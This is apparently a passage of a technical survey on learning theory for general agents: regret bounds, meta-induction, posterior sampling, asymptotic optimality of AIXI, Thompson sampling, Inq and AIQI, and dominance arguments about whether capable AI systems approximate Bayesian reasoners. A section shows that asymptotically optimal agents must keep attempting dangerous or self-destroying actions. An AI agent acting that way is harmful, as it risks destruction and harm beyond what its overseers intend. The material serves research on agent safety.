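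The standard method gives each strategy a weight proportional to e^(−η × its total loss so far), where η sets how quickly the weights respond. For bounded losses that are convex, meaning that an average of predictions never does worse than the average of their losses, a suitable η keeps the regret per round below about

1.77 · √(ln N / n)

Over 10,000 rounds, this is 0.027 with 10 strategies and 0.066 with a million, on a scale from 0 to 1. For log loss, η = 1 and equal initial weights turn the method into an ordinary Bayesian mixture. Its total regret is then at most log₂ N bits, because each strategy starts with weight 1/N.

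So the equal initial weights on the pool are a prior too. Sterkenburg notes that the learner could start with unequal weights w₀, which replaces ln N in the log-loss bound with −ln w₀. An infinite pool requires unequal weights, but for a finite pool the weights hardly matter in the long run. The choice of pool matters much more, because a learner that does as well as the best of ten poor strategies still predicts poorly.

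### Meta-induction and no free lunch

David Hume argued that the past success of induction cannot justify relying on it in future, because that inference would itself be inductive. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, defends an answer based on expert advice. Meta-induction applies induction to methods of prediction, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. In the long run, it provably does at least as well as the best accessible method in every possible history, without a prior over histories. Schurz adds an empirical premise that scientific methods have so far predicted better than rivals such as horoscopes. Meta-induction therefore gives more weight to science at present, but it would start to give more weight to a clairvoyant who began to predict better than scientists.

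Sterkenburg thinks this argument largely succeeds, but that it justifies following science only for now. The guarantee applies to meta-induction, which might later favour a different method.

Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, objects that no method of prediction is better than any other on average. Among all binary sequences of a given length that begin with the same history, half continue with 0 and half with 1. So any rule is wrong half the time on average, whether it is meta-induction or a rule that always favours the methods with the worst records.

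Wolpert denies that this argument assumes all sequences are equally likely. His second theorem averages over all possible priors instead, so if method A does better than B under some priors, B must do correspondingly better than A under others. One of his examples compares cross-validation, which tests two rules on held-back data and picks the better one, with a method that picks the worse one. One rule predicts whichever outcome has been more common and the other predicts the opposite, so the two methods always disagree. Under some prior, picking the worse rule beats random guessing, so cross-validation must do worse than random guessing under that prior.

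Schurz replies that an unweighted average over sequences is a uniform prior over sequences, and that an unweighted average over priors is a uniform prior over priors. He illustrates this with a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so that the next flip has an expected probability of 1/2. The example works for a single flip, but over repeated flips the same assumption leads to Laplace's rule, which does learn from experience. His conclusion is still correct for Wolpert's theorem, because the theorem averages over all distributions on whole sequences, and by symmetry that average gives every sequence the same probability.

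Schurz also answers the cross-validation example. The guarantee for meta-induction covers only methods whose predictions it has access to. Once the rival method is in the pool, meta-induction does almost as well as the rival in any history where the rival succeeds.

Both theorems are true, and they concern different quantities. In the earlier example, one strategy always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome. Averaged over all sequences of 10,000 bits, both strategies and their meta-inductive combination lose 0.5 per round. On the sequence of all ones, the strategy that predicts 0 loses 1 per round and the combination loses at most 0.015. The combination has a large advantage over one of the strategies only when one symbol is much more common than the other. Either symbol makes up at least 60% of the bits in fewer than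 one sequence in 10^80, so these cases have almost no effect on the average.

Meta-induction's loss is provably close to that of the best method in the pool on every sequence, but this loss may still be high, and meta-induction may not beat a given rival on most sequences. Wolpert's theorem shows that all methods have the same expected loss if all sequences count equally. Methods can still differ in worst-case regret, as Wolpert agrees, but he argues that in standard Bayesian decision theory such a difference is no reason to prefer one method to another. That is correct for someone who has a prior and minimises expected loss. Someone without a prior can still use the regret guarantee, but has to choose the pool.

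### Acting in episodes that restart

An agent can get a similar guarantee if its environment keeps returning it to the start. Suppose it acts for K episodes of H steps each, all beginning in the same state. At each step, it sees which of S states it is in and chooses one of A actions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities of rewards and next states depend only on the current state, the action and the step within the episode. Even a terrible mistake can then reduce the agent's total reward by at most H, the most it can receive in one episode.

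Posterior sampling is a simple Bayesian method for such problems. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one model of the environment at random from its posterior, works out the best policy for that model and follows it until the episode ends. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved in September 2026 that its expected regret is at most of order

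√(SAH³K)

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate for every prior. Earlier proofs either had a worse rate or required, for instance, that the agent's beliefs about different states be independent. The new proof allows any joint prior, so what the agent learns in one state can change its beliefs about all the others.

For S = 10, A = 5, H = 10 and K = 10⁶, the expression is √(5 × 10¹⁰), or about 224,000. The agent could earn at most 10 million, so this would be a loss of about 2%, or 0.22 out of 10 per episode. Four times as many episodes would double the total loss and halve the loss per episode.

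These figures leave out the logarithms, which are large here. The full bound is

C · √(SAH³K · βL) + C · S²AH² · βL

where L = 2 + log K, β = log(c₀S²AHK²), and C and c₀ are constants that Goo and Hong don't specify. Even if both constants are 1, the bound is about 34 million for a million episodes, which is more than the total reward available. At 100 million episodes it is about 114 million out of a possible billion. So the theorem is informative about how regret grows, but it guarantees nothing yet for the first million episodes of this example.

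The proof starts from the fact that if the true environment is drawn from the agent's prior, then after any history it has the same distribution as the sampled model. The optimal reward in the sampled model therefore equals, on average, the optimal reward in the true environment. The agent loses reward only when its policy earns less than the sampled model predicts. That can happen only if the model is wrong about states and actions the agent encounters, and each encounter gives the agent data to correct the error.

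### Regret averaged under the agent's own prior

The expected regret in this theorem is an average over environments, weighted by the agent's own prior. Regret is never negative, so if the prior gives an environment weight w, the regret there is at most the average divided by w. In the example with a million episodes, dividing 224,000 by any w below about 0.022 gives more than the 10 million available, so the theorem gives no useful bound for that environment, even if we ignore the logarithmic factors.

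The two-action example shows that this can really happen. Suppose each episode has a single step, and let w again be the prior weight on ν₁, where the new action is the better one. Posterior sampling tries the new action only when it draws ν₁, which happens with probability w in each episode until it learns the truth. If ν₁ is the true environment, the agent waits through an average of 1/w − 1 episodes first, and each costs it 0.5. If ν₂ is the true environment, it eventually tries the new action once and loses 0.5. Its expected regret under the prior, over any number of episodes, is therefore at most

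w · 0.5(1/w − 1) + (1 − w) · 0.5 = 1 − w

For w = 2^(−20), the average regret is less than 1, but the regret in ν₁ is about 524,000. A predictor with the same weight on the true source would lose at most 20 bits, but this agent gathers no evidence for ν₁ while it waits. If w is zero, the agent never tries the new action, so its regret in ν₁ grows forever, while its average regret under the prior is zero.

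Frequentist algorithms, which don't use a prior, have regret bounds that hold separately in each environment of the class. Goo and Hong cite UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration) as one that achieves the minimax rate. It adds a bonus to its estimate of an action's value, and the bonus shrinks as the agent collects data on that action. An agent that was optimistic in this way about ν₁ and ν₂ would try the new action in the first episode, and its regret would be at most 0.5 in either environment, whatever their prior probabilities.

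The class of environments plays the role of the prior in such a bound. The designer has to know that the agent can see the state, that there are at most S states, and that every episode starts afresh. A small S is a strong assumption for a general agent, because if everything so far might matter, each history has to count as a separate state. With two actions and two possible percepts, there are 4^29, or about 3 × 10^17, histories before step 30. The expression √(SAH³K) then stays above the total available reward until the number of episodes, K, reaches about 10^19.

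### One choice that cannot be undone

All of these guarantees for agents fail if a single choice is permanent. In Kosoy's trap example, one of two actions leads to full reward and the other to none forever, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If the environment restarts every 10 steps, the agent can start with either action. At worst it loses 10 units of reward in the first episode and then chooses correctly in every later one, so its regret never exceeds 10.

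Suppose the environment never restarts and the agent acts for m steps. Let q be the probability that its first action is a. Its expected regret is (1 − q)m in the environment where a is right and qm in the one where b is right. These add up to m, so at least one is m/2 or more. With m = 10 million, m/2 is 5 million, compared with a regret of 10 when the environment restarts. So no algorithm can have a regret bound that holds in both environments and grows more slowly than m.

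The bound for posterior sampling is also uninformative in this case. Without restarts, the agent has a single episode, so K = 1 and H = m, and √(SAH³K) becomes m · √(SAm), which is at least m, the largest possible regret.

A Bayesian who thinks that a is right with probability w has an average regret of min(w, 1 − w) · m. This is small only when the prior is confident. With w = 0.99, the average is 0.01m, but the regret in the less likely environment is still m.

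Expert advice does not avoid the problem, even though its guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes. The guarantees compare the learner with what each strategy would have earned in the rounds that actually occurred. Suppose one strategy always recommends a, the other always recommends b, and the agent starts with b when a was right. From the second step on, every action earns 0, so both strategies score 0 in the remaining rounds. The agent's measured regret is only 1, although always choosing a from the start would have earned m.

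## Asymptotic optimality and what it costs

No algorithm can guarantee low regret when a single mistake is permanent, because regret compares the agent with someone who chose correctly at the start. Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually does as well as anyone could from the position it has reached. Some agents achieve this in every computable environment, using any prior that has finite entropy and gives each environment positive weight. But to do so, they must keep trying actions they expect to turn out badly.

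### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of the standard. Let h_t be the history before step t. Write V(π, μ | h_t) for the value of policy π in environment μ from that point on, and V\*(μ | h_t) for the highest value any policy could get from there. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, for every environment μ in the class,

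V\*(μ | h_t) − V(π, μ | h_t) → 0 as t → ∞

with probability 1, on the histories that π itself produces in μ. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap vanishes instead:

(1/n) Σ [ V\*(μ | h_t) − V(π, μ | h_t) ] → 0 as n → ∞

where the sum runs over the first n steps.

Suppose one arm of a bandit always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and the agent pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, and mistakes keep getting rarer, so it is weakly optimal. But it is not strongly optimal, because the gap returns to at least 1 − γ at each of those steps, no matter how late they come.

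The definition calculates both values from the agent's own history. In Kosoy's trap example, an agent that starts with the wrong action receives a reward of 0 forever, but even the best policy would receive 0 from that point. The gap between the two values is therefore zero from the second step on, and the agent counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out themselves and thought it was unavoidable for learning agents in environments with traps.

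### When a Bayes-optimal agent is self-optimising

Under an older and stricter standard, a policy is self-optimising if its value converges to the best available after any sequence of past actions, even if the agent did not choose them. Hutter proved in 2002 that if a class of environments has any self-optimising policies, the Bayes-optimal policy is one of them.

The proof takes some self-optimising policy and averages its shortfall over the class, using the agent's current posterior weights. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value under those weights, so its own average shortfall is no larger. Its shortfall in the true environment is therefore at most

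average shortfall of the other policy / posterior weight of the true environment

The numerator tends to zero, and with probability 1 the posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number. So the prior affects how fast the agent's value converges, but not whether it converges.

Hutter's main example of a suitable class is the ergodic Markov decision processes, in which some policy visits every state infinitely often. The agent's horizon must also grow without limit, so that a long period of exploration becomes a negligible part of it. Geometric discounting does not satisfy this condition. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, suppose the agent has not yet tried the new action. Trying it loses 0.05 of value in ν₂ and ignoring it loses 0.5 in ν₁. These losses stay the same at every later step, so no policy can bring both to zero.

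Now let the reward at step k have weight 1/(k(k + 1)) instead. The rewards from step k on then have a total weight of 1/k, so step k makes up only 1/(k + 1) of that total. The agent that gave ν₁ a prior weight of 0.08, and never tried the new action under geometric discounting, now tries it after about 20 steps. With a prior weight of one in a million, it would wait about two million steps.

### Why AIXI and every other deterministic agent fall short

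The class of all computable environments has no self-optimising policies, so Hutter's theorem does not apply to it. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in this class. Orseau proved that it is not in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010), and extended the result to any fixed prior. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key to the proof was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

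Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give a small example of how this happens. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or it may pay 0 forever. The agent gives "forever" a prior weight of 1/2 and divides the rest among the possible values of i, with less weight on later ones. With γ = 0.9, trying action 1 at the start has an expected value of at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for ignoring it. But suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives 0. The probability of "forever" is then 102/103, and another attempt is worth at most

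102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

The agent never tries action 1 again, because it would get new evidence about that action only by trying it. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy, Bayesian or otherwise, is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class. Suppose discounting is geometric with γ = 0.9, and the action "up" always gives reward 1/2 while "down" always gives 0. Each "down" puts the policy's value at least 0.05 below the optimal value, so a policy whose gap tends to zero must stop choosing "down" after some step T. Now consider an environment that is identical until step T, after which the first "down" gives 0 and every later one gives 1. The policy receives the same rewards as before, so it never chooses "down" after step T, and its value stays at 1/2 when the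 optimal value is 0.9. A program can run this environment given only the number T, so the environment belongs to the class. The full proof uses longer runs of "down" and covers every computable discount function.

Weak optimality allows occasional exploration, so this argument does not exclude it. But Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable deterministic policy achieves it, because an environment can run a copy of the policy and give a reward of 1 only when the agent acts differently. With the discount 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy achieves it, computable or not. Half of the weight that remains at step t then lies beyond step 2t. An environment can give its best reward only after the agent takes bad actions from step t to step 2t. An agent that keeps testing for this possibility spends too much time on bad actions, while one that stops testing may miss the reward. The growing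 horizon that helped the Bayesian agent in the two-action example therefore makes the general problem harder.

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter constructed a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments. It has a fixed list of environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history is the true one. At step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions. It explores for only about a hundred of its first million steps. The bursts get longer without limit, so one of them will eventually contain whatever sequence of actions is needed to expose an error in its model.

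### BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq

BayesExp, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, extends weak optimality to environments with random outcomes. It usually acts like AIXI, but when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount by exploring, it spends a whole horizon on the actions it expects to change its beliefs most. The threshold shrinks over time, so no useful experiment stays below it forever. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the exploration periods become rare. BayesExp needs a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age.

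Thompson sampling explores without measuring information. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) applied it to general environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. These environments have no episodes, so the agent draws one environment at a time and acts for one effective horizon as if it were the true one. The true environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent continues to draw it. If the agent draws an environment in which a different policy wrongly appears better, it tries that policy, and the environment loses its weight when the results don't match.

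Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap at step t tends to zero. The agent may still make bad mistakes infinitely often, provided they become less and less probable. In general, neither optimality in mean nor weak optimality implies the other. Leike and colleagues left open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, though Cohen and colleagues later listed it as weakly optimal.

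It is not strongly optimal. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, one action gives a reward of 1/2 and another gives none, but taking the second action twice in a row might give access to a better reward from some unknown step on. The agent has to keep testing this possibility. The true environment has no better reward, so after taking the second action once, the best plan is to turn back. But the agent is committed to the environment it drew, so it takes the second action again. With γ = 0.9, this leaves it at least 0.045 short of the optimal value, and it happens infinitely often.

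In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) avoided this problem with an agent called Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length m. It takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to the information it expects from the whole expedition, capped at 1/(m²(m + 1)). Because it decides afresh at each step, it can abandon an expedition at any point, and its value does not collapse whenever one begins.

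Lattimore and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to Inq because Inq explores at random. The gap is measured before the agent chooses whether to explore, so it depends on the probability of exploring. That probability can tend to zero even if the agent never stops exploring. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t will, with probability 1, explore infinitely often. Inq's probability of exploring also tends to zero, because a prior with finite entropy leaves only a finite amount to learn. This can happen only if expeditions of every fixed length eventually stop being informative. Inq must then accurately predict the consequences of every course of action over that length, including those it doesn't take, so it can choose the best one.

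The proof requires a horizon that does not keep growing, a condition that geometric discounting meets. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent can be strongly optimal without this condition. They also note that no computable policy can be strongly optimal in the full class, even if it uses randomness. The nearest computable counterpart is a weakly optimal agent described in Leike's thesis. This agent is limit computable, meaning that a program can approximate it ever more closely but cannot compute how close the approximation is.

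### AIQI

All these agents plan with a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar result for AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), an agent that has no such model. For each action it could take now, AIQI uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors to predict its return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next H steps. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a fixed probability τ it picks an action at random.

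AIQI cannot record the return from an action immediately, because that return is unknown until H steps later. It therefore runs N predictors in rotation, with N at least H. Each predictor receives a return only at every Nth step, by which time its earlier returns are complete.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that with probability 1 the gap eventually stays below any level greater than ε. The designer can make ε as small as they like but not zero, because AIQI never stops taking some random actions. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem holds with τ = 0.001, H = 66, N = 104 and returns rounded down to the nearest thousandth.

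The proof needs a "grain of truth", meaning that the mixture must give positive weight to the correct return-predictor. This condition is harder to meet than for AIXI, because AIQI's returns depend on what AIQI will do, which depends on the mixture. The class of predictors must therefore contain a correct description of an agent that uses the whole class. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The designer still has to choose a class, which must consist of predictions about the agent itself.

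Unlike AIXI, AIQI is not guaranteed to be self-optimising, even when a self-optimising policy exists. Suppose a door leads to a room where turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives no reward, and AIQI inherits the history of an agent that always went through the door and turned right. AIQI learns from this history that going through the door leads to no reward, because it learns the door's value for an agent that then turns right. An agent with a model of the room could work out the reward for turning left.

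### How exploration frees a dogmatic agent

Suppose a dogmatic prior covers only two environments, and the familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 in both. In the first, which has a weight of 0.99, trying the new action leads to reward 0 forever. In the second, ν₁, which has a weight of 0.01, the new action always gives a reward of 1. A Bayes-optimal agent expects 0.01 from trying the new action and 0.5 from avoiding it, so it avoids it. Rewards of 0.5 never change the weights, so if ν₁ is the true environment, the agent gets half the reward it could forever.

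Now force the agent to take the new action with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t. The probability that it still hasn't done so after n steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

which is 0.1% after 999 steps. The first reward of 1 refutes the threat, and from then on the agent prefers the new action. This would work just as well if the prior weight of ν₁ were one in a billion, because the schedule takes no account of the prior.

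But a fixed schedule is not always enough. If the new action gave a reward only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent would have a 42% chance of never taking it at any of those steps. Cohen and colleagues cite this kind of environment as a reason to make exploration depend on what remains to be learned. But what an agent expects to learn depends on its prior, so the prior determines how long the agent waits. For Thompson sampling, the average wait is again inversely proportional to the weight of ν₁. With the exploration constant that Cohen and colleagues used in their experiments, Inq's one-step expeditions would free the agent after about 18 steps when that weight is 0.01 and about 46 million steps when it is one in a billion. Inq's longer expeditions would shorten both waits. The prior can no longer trap the agent forever, but it can delay the agent for arbitrarily long.

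If the threat is real, the same schedule ruins the agent with probability 1. The agent then receives a reward of 0 forever and still meets the definition of strong asymptotic optimality.

### What the standard leaves out

Asymptotic optimality guarantees nothing about an agent's performance at any finite time. An agent that acts at random for a billion steps and then switches to Inq's method is also strongly optimal. Discounting makes this worse, since those early steps carry almost all the weight in the agent's initial value.

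Leike and colleagues show how much reward an asymptotically optimal agent may lose before it learns. Suppose a bandit has 1,001 arms. The first is known to give a reward of 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With γ = 0.9, a Bayes-optimal agent that considers each of the other 1,000 arms equally likely to be the best always pulls the first. Over 1,000 steps, its regret is 10. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, so its regret is about 500. Thompson sampling catches up only after about 50,000 steps. Only Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal here, because the Bayes-optimal agent keeps losing 0.01 per step forever.

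Asymptotic optimality guarantees more in environments without traps. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that acts as badly as possible until step t and then switches to the best policy loses less and less from its earlier behavior as t grows. They prove that in such environments, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has regret per step that tends to zero, if the discount is well behaved and the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Under geometric discounting, though, recoverability is a very strong assumption, because the environment must allow faster and faster recovery as time passes.

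### Curiosity and destruction

An asymptotically optimal agent can hardly avoid traps in environments that contain them. Cohen and colleagues proved this under their No Heaven Assumption, which is that the agent's value in the true environment does not come arbitrarily close to 1, the highest possible value. Individual rewards of 1 may still occur infinitely often.

They call an event accessible infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring, and in that situation some computable plan, followed for k steps, would cause the event with probability above some fixed ε > 0. They prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment that meets the assumption, then with probability 1 every event either happens or stops being accessible in this sense. For weakly optimal agents, they prove the same about situations that recur in a positive share of all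 steps.

The proof shows that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. Suppose the agent carried out some plan only five times, although it kept getting the chance to do so again. Consider an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth attempt and then gives a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, and the agent cannot tell the two apart from its history. In this environment, the best achievable value would be 1 whenever the agent was one step from completing a sixth attempt, but the agent's own value would stay lower by a fixed amount, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, its probability of surviving 5,000 separate attempts is below 1%.

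Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event that the agent is destroyed, and deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. Either the agent is destroyed or destruction stops being accessible. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because they think a capable agent in the real world could always find a way to destroy itself. The theorem doesn't depend on that interpretation. An agent that had moved somewhere truly safe would satisfy it, as would one that had lost the use of its limbs. The theorem also applies to good events: a strongly optimal agent will either cure a given disease or lose the opportunity.

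The agent must make these attempts even if it considers them unwise. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump, because the definition treats an environment with a prior weight of 2^(−1000) the same as one with a weight of 1/2. AIXI fails this standard because it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

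The result depends on which environments the class includes. If a designer excludes every environment in which a sixth attempt at something dangerous leads to permanent reward, the argument no longer applies, but the designer then has to justify the exclusion.

### Is weak optimality the only standard left?

In 2015, Leike and Hutter concluded that weak asymptotic optimality was the only non-trivial standard available for general agents, because every policy is Pareto optimal, balanced Pareto optimality depends on the reference machine, and no policy is self-optimising in the full class. They listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. But they were dissatisfied with the weak version, because an agent can achieve it by walking into a trap, and because BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous.

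Later work has changed the list. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers only deterministic policies, and Inq, a randomised policy, is strongly optimal. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, and AIQI comes within any chosen ε of strong optimality without a model of the environment. These standards exclude some policies, including AIXI and, in the two-action example, any policy that always repeats the same action. They can also be met under a wide range of priors. But Leike and Hutter's objections still apply to all of them. Cohen and colleagues say that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything, even where the No Heaven Assumption fails. AIQI takes each available action with probability at least τ divided by the number of actions. If one of two actions were always fatal and τ were 0.001, it would survive at most 2,000 steps on average.

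Leike and Hutter ended by asking what a good standard for general agents would be. Cohen and colleagues offer one answer with Mentee, an agent that never explores on its own. When it expects to learn enough, it lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. Otherwise it acts as a Bayesian agent would. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability that it asks for help tends to zero, provided its horizon is bounded and its priors give positive weight to the true environment and to the mentor's actual policy. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

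This guarantee only requires Mentee to do at least as well as its mentor, so if the mentor never explores, Mentee's behaviour again depends on its prior. In the two-action example, if the mentor always takes the familiar action, Mentee tries the new one only if its prior favours doing so. Otherwise Mentee earns 0.5 forever, which still satisfies the guarantee because its mentor earns the same.

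## Whether capable agents must approximate ideal Bayesian reasoners

Some writers on AI safety have used results like the complete class theorem to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. The argument has two premises:

- A capable agent does not follow a policy that another available policy dominates.
- Every undominated policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

According to the dominance argument, capable agents approximate ideal Bayesian reasoners. The argument is attractive because dominance requires no prior, yet its conclusion seems to describe how the agent thinks.

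### The complete class theorem as a foundation

Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, defends the complete class theorem as a better foundation for Bayesian decision theory than the usual betting arguments. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose betting odds break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Money-pump arguments show that someone with circular preferences would pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Demski objects that both rely on hypothetical trades, and that belief is not the same as willingness to bet. The theorem concerns the decisions an agent actually faces. If another policy dominates the agent's own, we can help the agent by pointing this out, without imagining anyone exploiting it.

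In Demski's example, an agent plans to take an action worth 2 in each of two possible worlds. Flipping a fair coin to choose between two other actions has an expected value of 5.5 in each world, so the agent can do better in expectation without knowing which world it is in.

Demski also wants to avoid assuming any probabilities at the start. In the usual version of the theorem, each state fixes the probability of each observation. Demski instead treats observation errors as part of the world, so "zero degrees, and the thermometer shows one degree" is a different world from "zero degrees, and the thermometer shows zero".

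The theorem still holds, but it now excludes much less. In the earlier medical example, the same change made the doctor who treats only after a negative test admissible. An agent that learns from evidence has to connect its responses to different observations, and this version of the theorem does not require that.

Even in the usual version, the agent may choose without using the prior. A reader of Demski's essay made this point with Nash bargaining, a method for dividing gains between two parties. The result maximises some weighted sum of the parties' utilities, but nobody uses those weights to find it. Demski basically agreed. Similarly, a statistician can use the minimax estimate of a coin's bias without believing the prior that makes it Bayes-optimal.

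The theorem also doesn't require an agent to act on a prior it already has. In the two-action example with γ = 0.9, someone who is 99% sure of ν₁ expects about 0.99 from trying the new action and 0.5 from never trying it. Never trying it is still undominated because it does better in ν₂, and it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that this person doesn't hold.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

The complete class theorem assigns a numerical loss to each action in each state, so it assumes that the agent can compare any two outcomes. Critics of the argument about AI point out that without such an assumption, no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Savage, derived expected utility from axioms about preferences, but dominance appears in neither theorem. Dutch book arguments restrict an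 agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences.

The disputed axiom is completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent violates it by having a gap in its preferences, which differs from indifference because a small improvement to one option may not settle the choice. Someone who is indifferent between two flats will choose one if it becomes slightly cheaper, but someone who can't rank a career in medicine against one in music may still be unable to after a small rise in doctors' pay.

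Ruth Chang suggested a money pump against such gaps in preference, and Johan Gustafsson later discussed it. Let A be the medical career with the pay rise, A⁻ the same career without it, and B the career in music. The agent prefers A to A⁻ but cannot rank B against either. It might trade A for B and then B for A⁻, ending with a career it likes less than the one it started with.

The critics reply that the agent can adopt a rule never to take an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would refuse to trade B for A⁻. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A⁻ to B. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead, the rule protects it from every money pump of this kind. The agent avoids dominated strategies even though no utility function represents its preferences.

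Defenders answer that informal summaries of a theorem always leave out some of its assumptions, and that dominance arguments do work for agents with complete preferences. They can also prove simple results of this kind directly. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds, with a negative price meaning that it demands payment. If it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, it must demand payment to return to world 1. Otherwise, a trader could profit by taking it through all three switches. The critics respond that this rules out circular preferences but does not show that the agent maximizes expected utility, and that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences. By then the two sides largely agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. One defender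 added that the case for AI risk also needs a separate argument that AI systems will be goal-directed.

The objection is weak in the theory of reward-maximising agents, because rewards are numbers, which the agent can always compare. It matters when someone applies the theorem to a real AI system, which may have no ranking of all outcomes. One could still find a utility function for such a system by counting its entire history as the outcome and giving the highest utility to whatever it does, but the same method would work for any system.

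### What "approximately Bayesian" could mean

Even if capable agents have complete preferences, the second premise is too weak to predict what they will do. Every deterministic policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior over computable environments, so we can't rule out any of these policies if we know only that an agent is Bayes-optimal for some such prior.

People who use the argument usually want a stronger conclusion, which may be that the agent behaves as a Bayesian with a particular prior would. That claim does exclude some behaviour. In the earlier bandit problem with two pulls and a uniform prior over the unknown arm's success rate, a Bayesian stays with that arm after a success and switches after a failure, so an agent that does the reverse is not Bayes-optimal for that prior.

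The claim that capable agents must approximate ideal Bayesian reasoners may also mean that they compute posterior probabilities internally. Even perfectly Bayes-optimal behaviour does not imply this. A program that stays after a success and switches after a failure is optimal in the bandit problem, but it contains no estimate of the success rate. In a longer problem, a large enough table of responses would do just as well. Conversely, a program could compute every posterior correctly and still choose bad actions.

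If an agent avoids dominated policies, this supports only the claim that some prior would make its behaviour optimal. Concluding more requires a stronger premise about what the agent can do, such as that it achieves low regret across a specified set of tasks.

### Extracting a world model from a competent agent

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) started from such a premise. They considered agents that cope with distributional shifts, which are interventions on the process that generates the agent's data, such as a change in how often some feature occurs. They proved that an agent with bounded regret across a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of this process, and that an optimal agent must have learned an exact one. *An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”* gives the intuition that an agent that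 keeps control of its utility despite disturbances to the world must account for the variables that affect utility, then the variables that affect those, and so on.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The paper assumes that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

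Let P be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens and colleagues show how to compute an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives the agent goals that force it to choose between two alternatives. One first action commits the agent to taking action a in state s a fixed number of times and reaching s′ at most k times. A different first action commits it to the same number of tries but reaching s′ more than k times. The agent's first action therefore shows which alternative it treats as more likely to succeed. Repeating this for different values of k shows at which k the agent changes its choice.

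Suppose P is 0.3 and each goal involves 100 tries. The best possible chances of success are then as follows:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 29 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

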